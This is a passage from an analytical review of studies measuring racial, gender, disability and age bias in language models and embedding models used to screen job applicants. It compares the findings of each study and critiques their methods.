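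Webster observed that the effect of names differed by provider. Gemini-fast scored an underqualified résumé lower when it carried a name than when it had none, while Claude-fast scored a well-qualified résumé higher when it carried one. These results concern different résumés and one model from each company, so they don't show a pattern across either company's models. They also measure the effect of having any name, which can be large even when a model treats all groups alike.

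Three models appear in both of the large panels, so an auditor can check whether their order carries over from one test to the other:

| Model | Racial gap, Gao and colleagues | Gender gap, Gao and colleagues | Spread, Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 | 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 | 0.048 |

Gemini-2.5-flash does best on every measure, but DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 4.5 swap ranks between the American and Singapore tests. A buyer who used the American test to choose Claude Haiku 4.5 over DeepSeek for a job in Singapore would have picked the model with more than twice the spread there. Anyone who claims that one provider's models are fairer needs to specify the test and the groups.

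### Size

The most striking size contrast is between Llama-3.1-8B, with a racial gap of −3.01 points, and Llama-3.3-70B, with −0.16. The difference is about ten standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the strength of the bias may vary with scale. But the two models were also released four months apart, and Meta could have changed the post-training in between. Their gender gaps, −0.84 and −0.53, don't clearly differ, so whatever reduced the racial gap had little effect on the gender gap.

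Adding Llama 3.1 70B to the test would help separate the two explanations, because it is the same size as one model and from the same release as the other. If its racial gap were close to −3, the later release would probably explain the improvement, but if the gap were close to zero, size would be the better explanation.

Five of the open-weight models in the panel have their size in their name, and their gaps don't shrink steadily as size increases.

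| Model | Weights | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 120 billion | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | −1.04 | −0.63 |

In Tan and colleagues' panel, the largest Qwen3 model has the largest spread in its family. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models have spreads of 0.035 and 0.039, while the 235-billion-parameter model has a spread of 0.078. This comparison also can't separate the effects of size and release, because the largest model is a later update. That model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so an auditor should record both the total and active parameter counts.

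In *HALF*, the fairness of three Llama models in hiring rose with size, from 0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.47 at 8 billion. However, their average scores over all the high-stakes tasks were almost the same, between 45.5 and 46.8 out of 100. Very small models may be worse at hiring decisions in particular, but the 8-billion-parameter model again comes from a different release, which could also explain the difference.

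Size also can't explain the wide range in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results, because all six models have between 7 and 9 billion weights. The pay gap between the jobs for which the models chose women and men also varied when the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off so that women received half of the callbacks. The jobs for which Ministral chose women paid about 57 percent less than those for which it chose men. With Llama-3.1 they paid about 9 percent less, and with Llama-3 about 16 percent more.

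### Different sizes of bias, same direction

Models often favour the same groups, but to different degrees. Tan and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how similarly models ranked the groups, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. W ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, depending on the format and on whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Chinese men ranked first most often, and Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank last. But the largest spread between groups in the panel was almost four times the smallest.

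The agreement was weaker in female-dominated occupations, where only four of the 18 models ranked Chinese men highest, compared with 15 in occupations with a balanced mix of men and women.

The later models in Gao and colleagues' study also lean the same way on race, though the largest gap is more than twenty times the smallest. Rozado's models lean the same way on gender, but among Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's, some favour men and others favour women.

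When different models favor the same demographic groups, switching models may narrow the gap but still leave the same applicants at a disadvantage. Averaging several models' scores reduces random variation but can't cancel a bias they share. Applicants may also face the same bias at several employers, even if each uses a different model.

### Asking for an explanation

Tan and colleagues warn that explanations may amplify bias, based on small average increases. When they asked models for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict, the average spread rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in scoring.

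The results for individual models are much less consistent. In comparisons, the spread shrank for nine models and grew for nine. In scoring, it shrank for eight and grew for ten. The most uneven split was in distance from equal treatment in comparisons, which increased for 12 of the 18 models. Eighteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 24 percent of the time.

Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, no longer detected a racial gap in three proprietary models once they asked the models for reasoning. An employer therefore can't assume that requiring explanations will make a screener more or less fair.

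### Models that retrieve résumés

Embedding models, which rank résumés by similarity to a job description, need separate evidence. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested some of these models in a simulated candidate search. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100 percent of cases. They also found that résumé length and the frequency of a name affected which résumés were selected. These results are more than two years old and come from tests of an earlier generation of models.

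In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-weight embedding models in five languages. They created 669 pairs of freelancer profiles that differed only in signs of gender, such as pronouns, job titles and grammatical endings. In French, for example, "consultant expérimenté" became "consultante expérimentée". They then compared where the two profiles in each pair ranked in searches of 4,019 profiles.

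The table gives results for French profiles and detailed project descriptions. Direction ranges from −1 (every change in rank favours the masculine version) to +1 (every change favours the feminine version). The last column gives the percentage of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did.

| Model | Weights | Average change in rank | Direction | Both in top ten |
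|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed small | 33 million | 127 | −0.15 | 75% |
| E5 large | 560 million | 431 | −0.96 | 14% |
| BGE-M3 | 568 million | 152 | −0.36 | 59% |
| Arctic Embed v2 large | 568 million | 114 | −0.04 | 74% |

Three models of almost identical size behave very differently, and a model one-seventeenth as large is about as stable as the best of them. However, the small Arctic model's training focused on English, so it may be stable only because it is insensitive to French endings. All eleven models have fewer than 600 million weights, so the results can't show what happens at much larger sizes.

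Model family predicted bias better than size did in this test. All three E5 models strongly favoured masculine profiles in French, with directions between −0.93 and −0.99, while the four Arctic models were between −0.15 and +0.03. Jouanneau and colleagues think that design and training data probably matter more than the number of weights.

Language mattered even more. Large changes in rank also appeared in Spanish and German, but the average change in English and Dutch was less than half a place for every model. In English, the two versions often differ by only a few pronouns. All eleven models would have looked almost perfectly stable in an English-only audit.

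## How post-training and training data change the gap

Wang and colleagues studied how training affects the gap. They tested 29 models, 20 instruction-tuned and nine pre-trained, across 177 US occupations.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers took each occupation's requirements from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. They invented 100 candidates for each occupation, drawing their education, work experience, grade average, general skills and technology skills at random from realistic ranges. GPT-4o wrote job descriptions to match. Each résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not disabled. A block near the top stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, but did not name the disability.

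Every model chose between two candidates 400 times per occupation, or 70,800 times in all. The two résumés always came from different candidates, so they differed in qualifications as well as demographics. A regression separates the two influences:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)}=\beta_F\,\Delta F+\beta_B\,\Delta B+\beta_D\,\Delta D+\delta\cdot\Delta X+\lambda\,\Delta p$$

The left side is the log-odds that the model picks candidate $i$ over candidate $j$. Each $\Delta$ is $i$'s value minus $j$'s. For example, $\Delta F$ is 1 if only $i$ is a woman, −1 if only $j$ is, and 0 if they have the same gender. $B$ and $D$ are defined the same way for Black and disabled candidates, $X$ contains the five qualifications, and $p$ is the position in the prompt.

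The coefficient $\beta_F$ is the weight the model gives to the label "female" when everything else is equal. For the instruction-tuned models it is 0.119, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.119}$, or 1.13. These models therefore pick a woman over an equally qualified man about 53 percent of the time.

| Instruction-tuned models | Coefficient | Change in odds | Share of choices won against an equal candidate |
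|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.119 | +13% | 53.0% |
| Black | +0.079 | +8% | 52.0% |
| Disabled | −0.066 | −6% | 48.3% |

All 20 instruction-tuned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Some favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, so the 6 percent penalty is a poor guide to any one model. The effects of gender, race and disability were additive, so a disabled Black woman gained or lost no more than the separate coefficients would predict. The female advantage was larger in better-paid occupations, and the disability penalty was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people.

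Wang and colleagues compare these figures with a summary of 169 field experiments on human employers, who gave Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 percent fewer. The models instead tend to favor Black applicants. Their bias against disabled applicants is milder than the employers', but it is harder to say by how much, because forced choices don't compare directly with callbacks.

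### What post-training changed

The researchers matched ten of the instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained versions. They ran the regression on these pairs and let every coefficient differ between the two versions.

| | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
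| Education, per year | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% |
| Work experience, per year | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% |
| General skills, per standard deviation | +0.074 | +0.304 | 310% |
| Grade average, per standard deviation | +0.142 | +0.496 | 249% |
| Technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 | 235% |

The values in all eight rows grew by similar amounts after post-training. The paper's title, which states that alignment "amplifies" the role of race, gender and disability, is based on only the first three. The pre-trained models hardly responded to anything on the résumé, and the regression explained almost none of their choices. Post-training made the models respond to the whole résumé, including the demographic block.

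The ten pairs come from only three developers, and five of the pairs are Alibaba's Qwen models, so the percentages may not hold for other developers' models.

### Does post-training amplify bias?

Coefficients from this type of regression depend on how random the choices are, as well as on how much each factor matters. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, explains that each estimated coefficient is a ratio:

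$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the factor's real influence and $\sigma$ is the amount of unexplained variation. If post-training cut a model's unexplained variation to a quarter and changed nothing else, every coefficient would quadruple. In Allison's example, a study of biochemists, each published article seemed to raise men's odds of promotion about twice as much as women's. Once the analysis allowed for more unexplained variation among women, the difference was no longer significant.

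Wang and colleagues don't compare the growth of the demographic weights with the growth of the qualification weights, but their published coefficients make it possible. The female weight grew to 4.95 times its original size and the education weight to 4.52 times. Relative to education, then, the female weight grew by a factor of 4.95/4.52, or 1.10. Repeating this division for every group and qualification gives the following changes:

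| Compared with | Female advantage | Black advantage | Disability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | +10% | +14% | −44% |
| Work experience | +16% | +21% | −41% |
| General skills | +21% | +25% | −38% |
| Grade average | +42% | +47% | −28% |
| Technology skills | +48% | +53% | −25% |

A fivefold increase becomes an increase of 10% to 50%, and the disability penalty shrinks. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the estimates as independent, shows that all ten increases could be due to chance. The fall in the disability penalty is too large to be due to chance in every row except technology skills.

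Whether the absolute or the relative weight matters depends on how similar the candidates are. Between two equally qualified candidates, only the absolute weight matters. A disabled candidate won 49.1 percent of such choices before post-training and 47.8 percent after it, so post-training slightly widened the gap. If the disabled candidate has one more year of work experience, the same coefficients give 51.5 percent before and 57.7 percent after. The extra experience needed to offset the disability penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6. The extra experience a man needed to match an otherwise equally qualified woman rose from 3.3 months to 3.8.

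So "amplifies" is accurate for ties and near-ties, which are the cases a paired-résumé test measures, but it is misleading about how much weight a model gives to gender or disability compared with merit. An auditor who has a model's pre-trained version should report both comparisons.

### A second set of matched pairs

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten pairs from ten developers across 76 occupations. They used names to signal race and gender, and graduation dates to signal age. In each prompt, a model chose between two applicants. One applicant's name and graduation date stayed the same throughout, while the other applicant took on eight identities. Each version of each model made 121,600 choices.

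Post-training raised the selection rate by 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.1 for women, and lowered it by 3.6 for older applicants. Wang and colleagues found changes equivalent, near an even split, to about 1.9 points for Black candidates and 2.5 for women. The two experiments agree on direction for both groups. The weaker effects from names are unsurprising because a stated label is harder to miss.

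The shifts varied widely between models. Almost the whole average racial shift came from Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Their pre-trained versions selected Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than White ones, and post-training removed this bias, bringing the gaps to −0.2 and +1.0 (positive values favour Black applicants). Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 accounted for about half of the gender shift, because its preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. The shift against older applicants was more consistent, appearing in eight of the ten models.

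Absolute and relative weight also differ in this experiment. Qualifications explained 9.3 percent of the variation in the pre-trained models' selection rates and 16.5 percent in the post-trained models'. The share explained by race, gender and age together barely changed, from 1.5 to 1.6 percent, so their weight fell relative to that of qualifications.

Post-training improved the models' judgment but also made them agree with each other more, which hurt weaker applicants. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it. Among the post-trained models, the rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent depending on the applicant's race, gender and age, and was highest for older applicants.

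### Disability

Other experiments find a more uniform penalty for disability than Wang and colleagues did. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One reported a disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. In all 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who reported a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse.

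The forced choice probably exaggerates the penalty, since disability status was the only difference between the candidates. The prompt also included a long definition of disability that ranged from coeliac disease and past cancer to alcohol addiction and schizophrenia. The result shows which candidate these models tend to choose when nothing else separates the two, but it can't predict how many disabled applicants a deployed screening model would reject.

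A model can also harm disabled applicants through what it writes about them. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,820 hiring scenarios generated by six models and found far more ableist content about disabled candidates than about others. Some kinds, such as tokenism, increased sharply when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. Wang and colleagues found no such interaction between disability and gender or race in the models' choices. The bias in a model's text can differ from the bias in its decisions, so an employer whose recruiters read a model's summaries should test those as well.

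### What the Olmo 3 training data contain

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in the supervised fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, the only model family in their experiment with fully open data. About 110,000 of the 2.15 million examples concern safety. The researchers used language models, which they checked against human labels, to sort these safety examples by how closely they dealt with each group.

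Gender came up in 5.8 percent of the safety examples, race in 5.1 percent and disability in 4.6 percent. The gap between disability and the other two was larger in examples about how people perceive or treat the group, where disability appeared 22 percent less often than gender and 33 percent less often than race. In examples that argued for the group's equal standing, disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

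This evidence is a correlation across three groups in one model family. Each matched pair shares the same pre-training, so the pairs support the causal claim that post-training as a whole changed the weights. They can't show that the share of disability examples was responsible, because post-training also includes two million other fine-tuning examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, any of which could have had the effect.

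The shares of examples don't fully match the results either. Race appears more often than gender in both of the stricter categories, yet post-training added more to the female weight than to the Black weight across the ten pairs. A shortage of disability examples might explain why disabled candidates gained no advantage, but not why their penalty grew. Because Olmo 3's data and code are published, researchers could test the effect of this shortage directly by repeating the fine-tuning with more disability examples and measuring the penalty again.

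In another study of Olmo 3, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not specify the workers' gender. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times as high after preference tuning and 3.1 times as high after reinforcement learning. Simple word counts in the fine-tuning data explain little of this increase. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male words, and the examples that mentioned these 15 occupations mostly referred to men.

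Part of the first jump might come from the prompts, since the pre-trained model continued a first-person text while the later versions followed an instruction. This doesn't affect the later increases, but they are small compared with their margins of error. A model that writes more stories about women also won't necessarily favor them when screening résumés. When Bone and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo at each stage, its preference for women's names stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 points. Supervised fine-tuning erased a 2-point preference for Black names and raised the penalty for older applicants from 5 to 10 points.

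### Measurements inside the models

A language model processes a prompt through layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Wang and colleagues used these numbers to see where in Olmo 3 32B a demographic label starts to affect which candidate the model chooses. They first described both candidates in each of 1,770 pairs as White, male and not disabled. They then changed one label for the first candidate and recorded how far the numbers at each layer moved towards the answer "1", which selects that candidate. They subtracted the pre-trained model's result from the instruction-tuned model's.

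| Label added | Average shift over all layers | Shift at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.184 | +0.440 |
| Female | +0.094 | +0.267 |
| Disabled | +0.049 | −0.083 |

Post-training made little difference in the early layers. In the deeper layers, it moved the model towards Black and female candidates and slightly away from disabled candidates. Disability also had the lowest average shift in the two other pairs the researchers measured, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

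These measurements add limited information. The model produces its answer from the final layer, so the figures there largely reflect the choice it is about to make. The earlier layers show roughly where the groups diverge, but not which training examples caused the divergence. The large shift towards Black candidates also contrasts with Bone and colleagues' results for an Olmo model of the same size, in which post-training removed the advantage of Black names. The results may differ because the model processes stated labels and names differently, or because Bone and colleagues used a slightly later release, Olmo 3.1.

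### Rival explanations

Pre-training gives a model a starting point that post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse. The pre-trained models in Wang and colleagues' experiment already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates and against disabled ones, which is consistent with web text having created the gaps and post-training only exposing them. But pre-trained Gemma 3 and Granite 4 leaned clearly against Black names, and their post-trained versions didn't.

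A general increase in responsiveness to the prompt explains most of the growth in the ten pairs, since the weights on qualifications rose nearly as much as those on gender and race. But it can't explain all of it, because less randomness would multiply every weight by the same number. The weight on work experience grew 4.3-fold and the weight on grades 3.5-fold, a difference too large to be due to chance. Allison also points out that a change in randomness can't reverse a coefficient's sign, but Granite 4's racial gap changed direction.

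Developers also train models to avoid discrimination, and a model might learn to favour the groups whose mistreatment the training examples warn against. This would explain the advantages of women and Black candidates, and the worse treatment of disabled and older candidates if fewer examples cover discrimination against them. But training that successfully taught equal treatment would shrink every gap towards zero. This explanation also fits poorly with Olmo, where the advantage of Black names disappeared in the training stage that includes the safety examples.

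The last possibility is that models infer ability from group membership. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which an employer who can't observe an applicant's ability uses the applicant's group as a clue. An employer who expects less of a group will mark its members down most when information is missing, and may be more impressed when they show strong evidence of skill.

Wang and colleagues found signs of both patterns. Among instruction-tuned models, an extra standard deviation of general skill raised the log odds by 0.19 for a White man without a disability, 0.32 for a White woman, and 0.33 for a disabled White man. The résumés of candidates with no work history also lacked the job descriptions that would have shown their general skills. For these candidates, the female advantage fell from 0.136 to 0.096, and the disability penalty grew from 0.072 to 0.121. The Black advantage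 also fell, but that change could be due to chance.

Women and Black candidates kept an advantage even without a work history, so low expectations of these groups can't be the main influence on the models' choices. Low expectations fit the disability results better, but they don't explain why post-training increased the penalty. The researchers calculated that the changed rewards for qualifications added 0.037 to an average disabled candidate's log odds and that harsher treatment of missing information subtracted only 0.015, yet the log odds fell by 0.053 overall. The difference comes mainly from a deduction of about 0.09 for the disability label itself, regardless of qualifications, though that estimate is imprecise.

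The explanations Kamruzzaman and Kim collected suggest possible reasons for such a deduction. Models often wrote that a disabled candidate would need accommodations or adapt less easily, while crediting women and Black candidates with bringing diversity. But a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drove its choice.

Evidence from outside hiring offers little support for this explanation of race and gender gaps. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned models on prompts that mentioned occupations and demographic groups. The groups' relative expertise scores stayed largely stable after instruction tuning, although a new gap appeared against people described as having low incomes.

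One proprietary model showed only faint signs of statistical discrimination. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects on a ten-point scale. On average, a European woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the score by 0.002 points or less. The model did weigh some qualifications differently by group. For example, too little experience lowered a European man's score by 2.25 points, and the reduction for an Arabic man was about 0.07 points smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as applying fundamentally different criteria to different groups, which is a strong description of such small differences.

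### Why the cause stays hidden in proprietary models

Wang and colleagues tested six proprietary models, three from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and three from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. These models show the same kinds of demographic effects as the open-weight models, but none belongs to a matched pair, because neither company has released the pre-trained versions or the training data.

Testing only the finished model can't show where its gap came from. Suppose two proprietary models both have a female weight of +0.12. Post-training might have raised one from +0.03 and lowered the other from +0.20. An outsider can test only the finished models, and would measure the same gap in both.

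Comparing successive releases doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because a new release may also have new pre-training data and a different size. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain why the direction of bias differed between their 2023 model and the later ones, but they had no matched pairs to test this.

Post-training plausibly shaped the gaps in GPT-5 and Gemini too, given the evidence from open-weight pairs. But its effect varied so much among the open-weight models that an auditor shouldn't assume its size or direction in a proprietary one. The developers could measure the effect by running the same 70,800 choices on their unreleased pre-trained versions.

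## Whether a test result carries over to a working screener

A paired-résumé test changes only the detail that signals an applicant's group, but applicants to a working screener differ in everything else too. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a model in use on a European freelance marketplace by giving it every combination of skills, experience, pay and name. They point out that this design removes the correlations between attributes found in real data. It isolates the effect of each attribute, but it can't predict how many women or Black applicants a screener will accept. That also depends on who applies, how well the model recognises better applicants, where the employer sets the cut-off, and what vendors and recruiters do with the output.

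### Does the model pick the better applicant?

A model that accepted people at random would have no callback gap, so an employer also needs to know whether a screener can judge applicants. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tested nine models for this ability. The researchers collected 186 job descriptions and had a Google model and an Anthropic model write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a candidate weaker, or added one to three preferred ones to make a candidate stronger. The stronger candidate has all the weaker one's qualifications and more, so the right choice is clear without a recruiter's opinion.

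The researchers tested how models handle equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé without changing its qualifications and giving the two versions different signs of race or gender. The model could pick either candidate or abstain. Each range in the table shows the results for the two sets of résumés, and the last column covers software engineering jobs.

| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Abstained between equals |
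|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Llama-3.3-70B would do very well in a fairness audit but often fails to pick the better candidate. It nearly always abstained between equally qualified candidates, and it had one of the smallest racial gaps in Gao and colleagues' panel. But it also abstained when one candidate was clearly better. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, it picked the better candidate 43 percent of the time and abstained the other 57 percent. Llama-3.1-8B seldom abstained, and in about two-thirds of its errors it picked the worse candidate.

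The researchers prefer abstentions to wrong picks because a person can review the case after an abstention, but this helps only if the employer has someone to do the review. If the screening software treats an abstention as a rejection, a model that abstains often will screen out good applicants.

The models' success rate was on average 9 percentage points lower on real résumés than on résumés written by language models, although the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same.

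In the experiment, demographic preferences had the most effect when candidates were equally qualified. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured each race and gender at similar rates. Between equally qualified candidates whose résumés stated their group, the models wrongly picked White men 14 percent of the time and candidates from the other groups an average of 24 percent of the time. A paired-résumé test therefore measures bias where it is strongest, and any gap it finds will affect more people in a pool with many similarly qualified applicants.

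### Selection rates among real applicants

Eightfold, which sells hiring software, compared language models on real applicants in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and counted a candidate as successful if the employer invited them to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them. Nine language models and Eightfold's product, Match Score, rated how well each candidate fitted the job, and the researchers used each model's median score as its cut-off.

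Accuracy in the table is the chance that a successful candidate scores higher than an unsuccessful one, so 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. Each impact ratio is the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Racial impact ratio | Gender impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | Eightfold's product | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
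| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini | Proprietary | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | Proprietary | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | Proprietary | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

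Openness made no visible difference. The racial ratios average 0.73 for the six proprietary language models and 0.72 for the three open-weight ones.

All four authors worked for Eightfold, which benefits if employers conclude that general-purpose models are unsafe. The comparison also favoured Eightfold's product, because the company had trained Match Score, but not the language models, on hiring data. If the employers saw Match Score's ratings before choosing whom to interview, the measure of success partly reflects those ratings.

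The ratios are weak evidence about how the models treat race, because they combine several possible causes of a difference between groups. Software removed names and other personal details from every résumé, so no model could have reacted to a name. The groups may have differed in experience or skills, or applied for different kinds of job. The models may also have weighed details that correlate with race but have little to do with the job.

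Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias in the language models. Their best evidence is that Match Score, given the same applicants, selected from each demographic group at nearly equal rates and was more accurate than the language models, so the disparities were avoidable. But Eightfold had built safeguards against bias into Match Score, and those safeguards may have produced the nearly equal rates, so the rates don't show that the groups were equally qualified for the jobs they applied to.

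The headline ratios also don't show which groups are being compared. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 is for Native American applicants relative to Asian applicants. The model selected 65.9 percent of Black applicants and 68.5 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.96.

The models also selected different shares of applicants, about 68 percent for GPT-4o and 54 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, probably because many applicants tied at the median score. Selecting a smaller share lowers Llama's ratio of selection rates, even if its scores differ no more between groups than GPT-4o's. The ratios for Native American and Asian applicants are 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for Llama. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the difference in scores between the two groups is almost the same for both models, at 0.49 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Llama.

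### Separating qualifications from other influences

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure these influences separately. They built 60,884 invented résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states went with gender and race roughly as they do among real workers. Four language models, and four models that can also read images, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers then split the average difference between groups into three parts:

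$$\text{total}=\text{qualifications}+\text{proxies}+\text{direct effect}$$

The first part comes from differences in education and years of experience. The second comes from names and addresses, which can stand in for a person's demographic group. The direct effect is the part that remains.

Suppose men and women get the same average score for a job because men's longer experience adds 3 points to their average and the model's preference for women takes 3 away. Comparing selection rates would reveal no problem, but a paired-résumé test would show that the model favours women. In 6 of the study's 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and group, a direct effect cancelled out the effects of qualifications and proxies in this way. In another 6, the difference came only from qualifications, which an employer may be able to justify. In 53, qualifications and proxies both had a significant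 effect.

The direct effect is harder to interpret. It was significant in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé had no photo and didn't state the person's group. The researchers conclude that the models inferred the group and used it. But a model can infer gender or race only from what is on the résumé, such as the name, and the method is supposed to count the effect of names as a proxy effect. The researchers merged categories when a variable had too many to analyse separately. If they did this with names, some of the names' influence would have ended up in the direct effect. An auditor should therefore trust the split between qualifications and everything else more than the split between proxies and direct effects.

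Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't check their estimates against a model with a known bias, and that people may disagree about which details count as qualifications. A home address is irrelevant to most jobs but could matter for one that requires the worker to live nearby.

### How pooled figures hide a disparity

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real screening decisions. It analysed 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, assessed between 2018 and 2022, without using language models or résumés. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a simple model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, then used the model to decide whether to recommend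 each applicant. We can't tell from these results how a language model would behave, but they reveal a problem with pooled figures that applies to any screener.

Across all jobs, the vendor's models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The researchers then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. About 10.6 percent of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9 percent of the applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 and 14.7 percent.

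The authors' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains the discrepancy with a screener that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
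| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures show perfect equality. Eightfold's ratios pool many jobs too, so they could hide such disparities. They could also exaggerate them if some groups applied more often for jobs in which every applicant scores low.

The summary's claim that the AI system "discriminated" in these positions goes further than the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the work, so they couldn't tell how much of each disparity reflected ability. They also didn't know the race of about 60 percent of applicants and left out positions with few applicants whose race was known, so they may have missed some disparities.

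Using one vendor for many jobs also leaves more applicants without a recommendation for any of them, which a test of a single decision can't show. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, where employers used a variety of screening methods.

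Language models from different developers may reject the same applicants. When Bone and colleagues had models choose between two applicants, they counted 17 percent of applicants as excluded across the models after post-training. When they repeated the experiment with models rating single applicants from 1 to 10, the share was about half after post-training, up from under 1 percent before it. The size of this effect therefore depends heavily on the answer format.

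### What recruiters do with a recommendation

Recruiters may not correct a biased screener. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, *No Thoughts Just AI*, people chose candidates with help from an AI that favoured one race. *BiasLab* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that people picked the candidates the AI favoured up to 90 percent of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

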